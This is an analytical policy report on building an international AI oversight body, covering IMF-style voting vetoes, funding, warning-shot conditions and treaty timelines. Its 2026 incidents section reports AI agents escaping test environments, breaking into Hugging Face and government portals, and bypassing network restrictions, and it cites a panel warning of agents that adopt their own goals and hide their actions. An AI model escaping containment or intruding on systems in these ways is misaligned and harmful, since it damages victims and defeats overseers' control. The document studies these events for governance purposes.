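A high majority requirement can give one member a veto without naming it, as at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member's quota largely determines how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has. Members holding 85 percent of the votes must approve any change to quotas or to the founding agreement. The United States held about 17 percent in 2010, so the other members could not reach 85 percent without it.

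In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that would double total quotas, move more than 6 percent of them to emerging economies and other underrepresented members, and amend how members choose the executive board. The Obama administration supported it, and more than 140 countries accepted it long before Congress consented in December 2015. The reform took effect in January 2016, the same month the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened. The delay may have helped China attract members to the bank. An AI treaty with an 85 percent rule and votes based on dues would give the United States the same power to hold up reform, and a long delay might strengthen China's case for a separate institution.

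### How the UN pays for its AI bodies

The two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 have no budget line of their own. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the Secretary-General to support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources". It encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and requires their contributions to be public. The bodies therefore rely on donations and on the staff of the UN, which is cutting posts. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) confirms that members allotted no new regular funding to the Dialogue.

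The panel and the Dialogue avoid vetoes by deciding very little. The Assembly appoints the panel's forty members for three years from a list that the Secretary-General recommends, with no more than two from any country or employer. It appointed the first forty over the objections of the United States. Inquirer reported that the US delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel's reports must not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary.

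The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will be more demanding because its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will give reluctant states a text to oppose. The Assembly may then decide whether and how both bodies continue, during a review in its session that opens in September 2027. Advocates of starting small could use that review to try to strengthen the panel, but they will need funding as well as proposed text.

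### What an AI body would cost

The OPCW employs roughly 500 people, so its budget is about €166,000 per employee, including buildings, travel and equipment. At that rate, a body of thirty people who receive and analyse incident reports would cost about €5 million a year. This estimate is probably low, because AI companies pay specialists far more than international agencies do.

Testing frontier models would cost much more. Britain's AI Security Institute has put its funding at about £66 million a year. The US Congress gave the American institute $10 million for 2024, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own. The British figure is the best guide to the cost of serious testing, though it excludes some of the public supercomputing available to the institute. If an international body matched the British funding and also rented 500 advanced chips all year at $2.50 an hour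 each, the chips would add about $11 million and bring the total to roughly €85 million, slightly more than the OPCW's whole budget.

The body would therefore need about seventeen times its founding budget to move from reports to testing. At 2 percent real growth a year, that would take more than 140 years. Members would have to approve a sudden increase, or use the national institutes' testers and pay only for coordination. Using the national testers would be much cheaper, but it would leave the body dependent on the governments whose companies it examined.

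The amounts are small for governments. If governments split €85 million by the UN formula, the United States would owe €18.7 million and Germany €4.8 million. If the United States and China stayed out and every other UN member joined, Germany would owe €8.3 million. Members of a smaller club would each pay more, but the cost alone would not prevent the middle powers from founding a body that tests models.

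### Founding remedies and their objections

Founders could make dues rise automatically, so that the body would not need a crisis to win each increase. For example, the treaty could raise a €5 million budget by 20 percent a year above inflation unless two-thirds of members voted to stop, until it reached €85 million after about sixteen years. Each state's parliament would still decide how much of its dues to pay, however. Since the 1990s, US law has generally capped American payments for UN peacekeeping at 25 percent of the cost, while the UN has usually charged more, so arrears build up even when relations are good.

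A reserve would give the body money when a serious incident activates its emergency powers. The WHO set up a contingency fund after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and can release money from it within a day. But half a year of testing on the British institute's scale would cost more than €35 million, seven times the small body's annual budget, and governments dislike leaving that much money idle. Secretariats also use reserves to cover late dues, as the OPCW has done. Founders would have to forbid this and exempt the reserve from any rule that refunds unspent money. They could instead ask members for binding pledges that the body could call in after an incident, though a government might refuse to honour its pledge.

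A levy on developers would reduce the body's dependence on parliaments. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers are a good precedent. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year has to contribute, wherever the ship or the oil comes from. An AI treaty could similarly charge companies according to their sales of AI services in member countries, so American developers would pay even if the United States stayed out.

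A body may go easy on the companies that fund it. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network, warns about technology sponsors using their money to gain political influence over the UN's AI work. A compulsory levy set by formula is safer than a donation, because a company cannot threaten to withdraw it. American retaliation is the harder problem. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Members would have to introduce the levy together and expect American tariffs in return.

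Members could also agree to approve the budget by a qualified majority (a set share above half) instead of by consensus. This worked for the OPCW in November 2018, when members approved the budget by 99 votes to 27 after Russia and its allies tried to block funding for a new team that would identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. However, an outvoted state may refuse to pay. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping operations that they opposed, although the International Court of Justice advised that the costs were UN expenses. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote in the General Assembly, which avoided formal votes for almost the whole session so that it would not have to enforce that penalty.

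A double majority, which counts both member countries and their contributions, is a reasonable compromise. When consensus fails, the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, requires approval from 60 percent of its participating countries and from countries that together provide 60 percent of its money. If an AI body used this rule and divided its dues by the UN's formula, the United States could not block the budget alone with 22 percent of the dues. The United States and China together could, because the remaining members would provide only 58 percent. Lowering the requirement to 55 percent of the money would remove that joint veto, but the two governments would then have less reason to join or to pay.

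## Which incidents move states to act, and what those of 2026 have produced

Good voting rules and a sound budget matter only if something makes members want a stronger body. Advocates of starting small expect a warning shot to do that, meaning an event that shows a much larger danger while leaving states able to respond.

People also use the term for near misses and demonstrations of capability. A near miss is a failure that could have done serious harm but did not. It serves as a warning only to those who hear of it, often just the company's own engineers. In a demonstration of capability, a developer shows what a system can do, without any failure, and others work out how it could be misused.

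Harm can also build up slowly, without a single event that forces a decision. In Sudan, drone strikes, including some by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

The Option Space, the newsletter that compared Chernobyl with Three Mile Island, defines a warning shot more broadly, as any event that makes extreme future risks vivid to policymakers and the public. Its examples include the discovery of the ozone hole and arguably the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After that release, several governments founded AI safety institutes and the EU amended its draft AI Act, but states signed only non-binding declarations. By this definition, warning shots are fairly common and usually have modest effects.

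### Five conditions from four cases

The Option Space starts from the political scientist John Kingdon's account of how policy changes. A problem has to become undeniable while a workable solution exists and the politics are favourable, and someone has to connect the three before the opportunity passes. After looking at four historical cases, the newsletter concludes that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions already hold:

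- An established body has the expertise and the standing to convene states and draft texts.
- The evidence of what caused the event is clear.
- The harm crosses borders, so several states have a direct stake.
- Governments' interests point in the same direction.
- A technical or legal remedy is ready.

The table applies these conditions to the newsletter's case histories. The entries simplify them.

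| Case | Body in place | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Remedy ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | IAEA | Yes | No | No | At home only | Stronger voluntary programmes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | UN Environment Programme | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol |
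| COVID-19 | WHO | No | Yes | No | Partly | Revised health rules, and a treaty without the United States |

The ozone case best shows how much had to be ready before states acted. Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years. By the time scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations. The manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and came to support regulation. The Reagan administration usually opposed new rules, but the scientific evidence convinced Secretary of State George Shultz, and the United States backed a strong treaty.

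Governments still dispute whether the virus that causes COVID-19 spread naturally or escaped from a laboratory, and the argument deepened distrust between the United States and China. Scientists shared genetic data within weeks, while rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses.

Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter, especially since Chernobyl and the ozone hole met all or nearly all of them. The cases do show that having an international body in place is not enough to make states act, since the IAEA existed in 1979 and the WHO in 2020. An AI body therefore can't be expected to grow after a disaster simply because it already exists.

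The choice of cases is another weakness. The newsletter chose well-documented cases that often come up in debates about AI, with varying outcomes. Forgotten accidents that led to nothing are unlikely to appear in such a sample, so it may make warning shots look more effective than they are. The newsletter also concedes that Chernobyl, the most famous warning to lead to treaties, is an imperfect example because nuclear accidents don't get much worse. With about the right amount of confidence, it calls its conditions "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

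After Three Mile Island, American power companies founded an institute that inspected their plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded an association modelled on it. This matters for starting small because an event too small to produce a treaty can still produce a model that people use after a larger one.

### Grading future AI disasters

Some supporters of a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, have imagined AI disasters and graded them on whether each would move governments to restrain AI. By their criteria, the disaster must be likely and must come early enough to leave time for prevention. People must feel its effects, find it sudden and surprising enough to change their minds, and blame AI for it. It must also provoke a backlash against further development, and a workable policy must be available.

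A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would easily pass the tests of suddenness and visible harm, but it would probably fail on attribution. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a virus would not show that its maker had used a chatbot. The developer's records might reveal the conversation, but a careful attacker would use several accounts or a model that runs on his own computers. Governments might also become less willing to restrict AI, because they would want its help designing vaccines. The timing might also be bad, because a severe pandemic could exhaust governments while companies kept building more capable systems.

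Military uses of AI are less likely to move states to act, because much of what AI does for commanders is secret and the visible parts have arrived gradually. Footage of armed robots in Ukraine is disturbing, but each step has looked like the next stage of an existing war. An army that sees machines destroyed in place of its soldiers will also want more of those machines.

A cyberattack on power or water supplies is the most plausible candidate for an incident that moves states to act. It could happen soon, and investigators can sometimes recognize an AI agent by the speed at which it works. Visible disruption matters more than technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but it led to petrol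 queues across the American south-east and a response from the White House. The weak point is again the backlash, because governments may see AI as part of the defence. After hackers linked to China misused Anthropic's coding tool in 2025, the company argued that the same abilities make its models essential for defence, and many governments would probably agree.

This analysis and The Option Space reach compatible conclusions by different routes. Both treat attribution and a ready remedy as central, and both find that severe harm alone does not reliably produce a good response. But they define success differently. The Option Space considers whether states would sign any kind of agreement, while the graded scenarios are judged by whether states would slow AI down, for which the backlash is essential. A narrow body that only receives incident reports depends on governments wanting information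 they don't have, not on the public turning against AI. A cyberattack that failed the stricter test could still make governments want that information.

### What happened in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI developers and the victims disclosed a series of intrusions that fit the definition of a warning shot fairly well, because they did little damage but suggested that much worse was possible. Most of the agents involved were being tested before release. The table draws on the companies' disclosures, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), and Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).

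| Target | What happened | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke in | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI then traced it to its agents |
| Three organizations, from April | Anthropic's models got internet access through a configuration error and broke in | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | An OpenAI agent opened non-public files | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
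| US Commerce Department and the markets regulator SEC, mid-year | OpenAI's agents accessed their websites | Transluce, an independent laboratory, found it |
| UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency | More than 16,000 instances of activity aimed at its system | OpenAI notified the agency |

By the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case and Meta had made its own disclosure, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

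One of The Option Space's five conditions, an existing institution, was only partly in place. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already existed, and it published an assessment of the Hugging Face attack about two months after the break-in became public. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls the attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of one route to losing control of AI. It adds that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is the best argument available for a reporting body. But the panel relied on what the companies and METR had already disclosed, and it offered options instead of recommendations.

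Nobody ran a channel for warning other countries. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. A few days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents with its own reporting protocol and left this case out. A narrow body with a contact list and a deadline would have replaced the public mailbox and prevented the delay of several weeks, but it could not have shortened the about two months before OpenAI knew of the intrusion.

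OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible, so attribution was unusually clear in that respect, but people still disagree about why the incident happened. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that three long-predicted conditions came together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability.

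Their objection has some support. According to New York Times reporting that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees had warned months earlier that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests, and were told that testing had to keep up with the release schedule. But the panel acknowledges this, describing neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and agents that adopt their own goals and hide what they do as the graver one.

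Who should act depends partly on which reading is right. If the attack resulted from negligence, national courts can handle much of it, and a legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. If it came from training methods that every developer uses, all states share the danger. Both could be true, but a government that wanted to avoid an international agreement would find the first more convenient.

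The intrusions crossed borders but caused little harm abroad. An Australian review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. UNCTAD's case stands out because its target was an international organization, but it did far less harm than the fallout on Swedish farms.

Governments' interests were far apart. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says that governments may agree that AI carries risks but disagree about which ones, particularly between the developed and the developing world. India, like the United States and China, did not sign the September Call. The sense of a common problem was stronger among the states that signed in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on the Government of the Netherlands' website, describes the risks as "inherently global", but only six governments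 signed it.

The remedies were only partly ready. Aviation and medicine have long experience with incident reporting and outside scrutiny, as the panel notes, but no group of governments had worked out a notification text for AI in advance, the way nuclear experts had before Chernobyl.

### What the companies did

Developers responded fastest. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In late September, after another agent bypassed network restrictions, it said it would stop training, testing and running its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses probably restrained frontier development more than anything governments did in the same months, but the companies could end them at any time.

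Their leaders also began asking for restraint. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and promised independent evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* recalls his warning that AI agents acting together might be able to seize the internet in six to twelve months unless developers put more into safeguards. It also notes that some observers suspect the large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford.

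Görgen reports that since July OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a self-regulatory organization, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. One of its tasks would be to define how developers report incidents. By the time governments set up a narrow body to do this job, the companies may already have defined the reporting rules. Adopting those rules could save time, but it would also let the companies decide what counts as an incident.

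### National inquiries and the White House accord

Australia's review covered its own portal, but a company in California holds most of the evidence about why the agent went there. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack did not prompt it.

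The main American response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Amodei. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing.

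The accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and has controls to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

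The clause on hacking directly addresses the summer's incidents. The third layer could be valuable because outsiders rarely get to check a developer's own tests. But the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company could choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

No public authority receives the reports, so the accord leaves out incident reporting, the one task the international plans have in common. If an agent broke into another Australian portal, the accord would not require anyone to tell the Australian government.

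Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Congress did so, the accord would become more useful to other countries, which could ask for the auditors' findings. Trump also floated a ten-person committee to oversee the industry but did not appoint members or give it powers.

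### Whether any international body gained a power

By early December 2026, no international body had gained a new power because of these incidents. They did help to produce declarations. The leaders behind the September Call cited them, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing followed within days. The only other results were proposals and scheduled dates.

The most substantial proposal came from Singapore. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly for a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, Biometric Update reports. He proposed beginning with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting, and pointed to the IAEA for verification later. This is close to the approach of starting small, but through a treaty. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to open negotiations,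 though it did not require any government to act.

UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting after learning that it had been a target. In November, Canada's Mark Carney called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). On 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

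Negotiations on autonomous weapons showed how far such support can fall short. A UN human rights expert had raised the issue in 2013. At the conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the talks required unanimity, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, Mother Jones reports. On 21 November delegates agreed to talk for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Any resulting rules may still be optional. The talks did not grow out of the July attack, so they are weak evidence of its effect. They suggest that a large majority of willing states cannot secure binding rules when unanimity is required, even when the harm is already visible.

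The incidents are less than five months old, and Chernobyl is almost the only case in which states adopted a treaty that quickly, so it is too early to conclude that they have failed to move states to act. Still, the result so far is roughly what one would expect from The Option Space's conditions, because the harm was small and the two leading powers did not share an interest in a common remedy.

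### When an incident speeds things up

An incident that shows a system is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. When agents can break into a well-known technology company without human direction, regulators are alarmed, but a general may see a weapon that a rival will also want. The government can then decide to build faster or to keep the technology under national control, and either choice makes international oversight less likely.

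At the signing of the accord, Trump drew the first conclusion, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and adding that there would probably be no second place. That day he also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Görgen, the order does not mention risk. A week earlier, at the United Nations, Trump had compared people who worry about AI to those who warn about climate change.

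American policy in June is the clearest example of national control. Anthropic had already limited its powerful Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners when Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models, which Fortune (2026) treated as a reversal of his earlier position. The same month, the government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

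The US government can evidently act quickly when it sees a threat to its own security. It did so without consulting an international body, which would have slowed it down. The episode gave countries that depended on those models a good reason to want a forum in which they had a say.

OpenAI's agents reached government websites in both Australia and the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the September Call, while Trump rejected international oversight. A likely explanation is that Washington can call in OpenAI's managers and Canberra cannot. If so, even an incident that hurts Americans may not push the United States towards an international body when the developer is American. An attack by a Chinese company's agents might change that, but Washington could just as easily respond with more export controls and a faster programme of its own. Only an event that hurt the United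 States and China at once, like the financial crisis of 2008, would be likely to bring them together.

National control could also disrupt incident reporting, the modest task on which a narrow body would depend. Records of how an AI agent broke into a network can help others repeat the attack. If the United States began to classify them, American companies might be unable to report an incident abroad even if they wanted to. The body's founders would have to agree in advance what a report may leave out, so that a government can keep the method of an attack secret and still warn the victim's neighbours.

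## How long strengthening has taken after past crises

Even when an incident persuades governments to act, AI systems will go on improving while they negotiate. Past crises give some idea of how long the negotiating takes. "Strengthening" can mean several different things, though, and the time to each is different:

1. Agreed text: governments settle the wording of a new rule or power.
2. Entry into force: the rule binds its first parties.
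3. Wide membership: it binds most of the countries that matter. Fifty states is a rough marker, but for AI the dates on which the United States and China join matter more.
4. Working practice: officials routinely do what the rule provides for.

The table shows the number of months from each crisis to the agreed text and to entry into force. The count uses calendar months, not exact dates, so a figure can be off by one month.

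| Crisis | What governments agreed | Body already in place | Months to text | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic sinks, April 1912 | Sea-safety convention, January 1914 | None | 21 | Never |
| Torrey Canyon oil spill, March 1967 | Two conventions on oil pollution, November 1969 | IMO, under an earlier name | 32 | 98 and 99 |
| Arab oil embargo, October 1973 | International Energy Agency, November 1974 | OECD, a club of rich economies | 13 | 27 |
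| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification convention, September 1986 | IAEA | 5 | 6 |
| Chernobyl | Assistance convention, September 1986 | IAEA | 5 | 10 |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | IAEA | 98 | 126 |
| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, May 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | IAEA | 72 | 79 |
| SARS epidemic, March 2003 | New International Health Regulations, May 2005 | WHO | 26 | 51 |
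| Lehman Brothers fails, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, April 2009 | Financial Stability Forum | 7 | 7 |
| Lehman Brothers fails | Basel III rules on bank capital, December 2010 | Basel Committee of bank supervisors | 27 | 52 |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Amended health regulations, June 2024 | WHO | 53 | 68 |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | WHO | 64 | Not yet |

The Financial Stability Board and Basel III are not treaties, so the last column gives the month the Board began work and the month banks began to phase in the Basel III rules. The 1974 oil agreement fully entered into force in January 1976, but its members had applied it provisionally from the day they signed.

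Some of the dates make governments look faster than they were. WHO members asked for new health regulations in 1995, eight years before SARS, but the revision stalled until the epidemic revived it. The Pandemic Agreement's text is still incomplete. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish the annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them, as WHO (2026) explained when the talks missed their May deadline. Developing countries want anyone who receives a sample to sign a binding contract on receipt to share the benefits, according to Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*. The World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year. In mid-November members again promised to finish by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports. That would be 88 months after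 the emergency began, and sixty states would still have to ratify the agreement.

### Whether a standing body saved time

In the table, the cases with a body already in place were not the fast ones, although advocates of starting small would expect them to be. Governments had no sea-safety organization in 1912 and no energy agency in 1973, yet they agreed on texts in 21 and 13 months respectively. The median for the ten results where a specialized body or forum already existed is about 30 months.

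The comparison is unfair for two reasons. Only thirteen governments negotiated in London after the Titanic sank, and only sixteen founded the International Energy Agency, whereas the WHO has more than 190 members. The agency's founders also borrowed the OECD's staff and offices, so they did not start from nothing.

The Option Space argues that the Chernobyl conventions would have taken years without the IAEA, noting that states spent nine years, from 1973 to 1982, negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. But it also cites the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which like-minded governments negotiated in 14 months outside the usual UN forum. A small group that wants the same thing can evidently move quickly without a secretariat. A body is more useful for bringing together governments that distrust each other, as the IAEA did with the Soviet Union and the West in 1986.

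An international body also helps after a treaty has been written. The 1914 sea-safety convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War intervened, and no organization had the job of reviving it afterwards. Governments adopted a replacement in 1929, which entered into force in January 1933, almost 21 years after the Titanic sank. Practical work began before there was a treaty. American ships started patrolling the North Atlantic for icebergs within weeks of the disaster, and the patrol became a permanent service that several countries paid for.

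By contrast, the WHO's new health regulations bound every member that had not opted out as soon as they took effect in June 2007, because the WHO's constitution already contained a form of tacit acceptance. Putting the regulations into practice took longer. Members had until June 2012, more than nine years after SARS, to build the required disease surveillance, and many asked for extra time.

### Notification came faster than inspection

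Chernobyl allows the clearest comparison because it led to two kinds of duty through the same agency. States took five months to agree to warn each other of nuclear accidents, partly because experts had already written guidelines and partly because the duty was light. They took 98 months to agree on how to run their own reactors safely.

Most of the difference came from reluctance rather than drafting time. Work on the Convention on Nuclear Safety began only after the IAEA's General Conference supported the idea in 1991, more than five years after the Chernobyl explosion, according to *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019). By then communism had fallen in eastern Europe, and the condition of the region's old reactors had become a separate concern. Experts from more than fifty countries then drafted the text in under three years, and 84 countries adopted it without a vote, according to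 Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety*. The convention was still mild, since it gives inspectors no right to demand entry.

The Model Additional Protocol is the closest precedent for giving an existing body more intrusive powers after a shock. Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency much wider inspection rights there, and from May its inspectors uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, some of it at the site they had been visiting.

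The agency first turned to powers it already had. In February 1992, nine months after the inspections in Iraq began, its Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at places a state had not declared. Existing agreements allowed for these, so no government had to ratify anything. A year later the agency demanded one in North Korea, which refused and announced it would leave the NPT. In 1995 the agency began further measures that also needed no new legal authority.

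The IAEA needed each state's consent for the remaining measures, and its Board approved the model text for that in May 1997. A state that accepts this text must report its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It must also let inspectors check these reports and give them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). Inspectors had mostly counted nuclear material, and now they could ask about research that involved none. An AI body that moved from reading incident reports to asking about unreleased models would be making a similarly large change.

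Each government negotiates its own protocol with the agency and may decline to have one. The table below compares uptake of these protocols with uptake of the notification convention, using the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) and the Dutch government's list of parties to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Time is measured in months, from the Chernobyl accident for the convention and from when inspectors began work in Iraq for the protocols.

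| When the rule took effect for | Notification convention | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The first state | 6 | 79 |
| The Soviet Union or Russia | 9 | 197 |
| China | 18 | 130 |
| The United States | 30 | 212 |
| The fiftieth state | 53 | 161 |
| The hundredth state | 280 | 232 |

The great powers were far slower to accept inspection than notification. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009. China did so a little over three years after signing, among the first fifty states. But NTI notes that the protocols of all five nuclear-weapon states "vary significantly" from the model, so joining early did not mean accepting the standard terms. The United States and China would probably want special terms for AI inspections too.

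In the last row, the more intrusive rule surprisingly reached a hundred states sooner. Accepting inspectors can reassure neighbours and suppliers of nuclear technology, whereas a country without reactors gains little from promising to report accidents. Even some countries with reactors were slow to join the notification convention. Belgium, for example, joined in 1999, nearly thirteen years after Chernobyl.

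Strengthening also takes longer when states wait for partners. Fourteen EU countries signed their protocols on the same day in September 1998, and the protocols took effect together on 30 April 2004. At the end of 2024, 143 states had a protocol in force, and another twelve had signed one but not brought it into force.

Even after a protocol takes effect, the IAEA can take years to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, including any that the country has not declared. For 2024 it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a protocol and a full safeguards agreement, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Morocco was on the list for the first time, thirteen years after its protocol took effect.

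### Applying a treaty before ratification

Governments can shorten the wait for entry into force by applying a treaty provisionally. When the Netherlands signed the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, it said it would follow the rules starting thirty days later, although it did not ratify until 1991. North Korea made a similar promise and has never ratified. The oil-importing countries that founded the International Energy Agency ran it under a provisionally applied treaty for more than a year.

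Provisional application is easy to end. Iran began applying its Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016, under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. Provisional application would therefore work better for an AI notification duty, which is easy to keep, than for a duty to admit inspectors, which a government may want to drop during a dispute.

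Speed also left gaps in the notification convention, which forty years later still does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. India ratified it while complaining of its "serious and inherent defects", chiefly this omission, and Egypt, Mauritius and Saudi Arabia recorded similar objections. India and Egypt relied on the nuclear powers' voluntary assurances that they would report such accidents anyway.

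### Crises that left nothing to time

The first table includes only crises that led to an agreement, so it can show how long agreements took but not how often crises lead to them. Three Mile Island, the anthrax letters of 2001, the West African Ebola epidemic and WannaCry led to no new international agreement. After Ebola, experts called for better coordination between countries, but no binding rules followed.

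Leaving out the failures makes the delays look shorter. In the table, the median time to an agreed text is about 27 months. Including those four crises, which never produced an agreed text, raises the median to about 43 months. An unknown number of other failures have been forgotten, so even 43 months is probably too low for a crisis chosen at random.

The omission also distorts the comparison between crises with a standing body and those without one. If crises without a body more often lead to nothing, as WannaCry did, the slow and failed cases drop out and only the quick ones remain. The table can't show how often this happens, but this distortion is one reason not to conclude that a standing body makes no difference.

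### The delays beside the pace of AI

METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, it found that the length at which models succeed half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every seven months since 2019. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80 percent success rate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, gives roughly four months.

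The next table shows how much longer tasks would become over three past delays if a trend held throughout. The 27-month delay is the time from the Salisbury poisoning to the new chemical schedules, and the Basel III text took just as long.

| Delay | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (warning duty after Chernobyl) | 1.25 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
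| 27 months (chemical schedules) | 6.75 | 108 times | 14 times |
| 72 months (text on inspections after Iraq) | 18 | 262,144 times | about 1,250 times |

METR estimated in the spring that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. If task length started at 16 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach about 38 hours (a working week) after five months, about 1,700 hours (ten months of full-time work) after 27 months, and 4.2 million hours (some two thousand years of one person's work) after 72 months.

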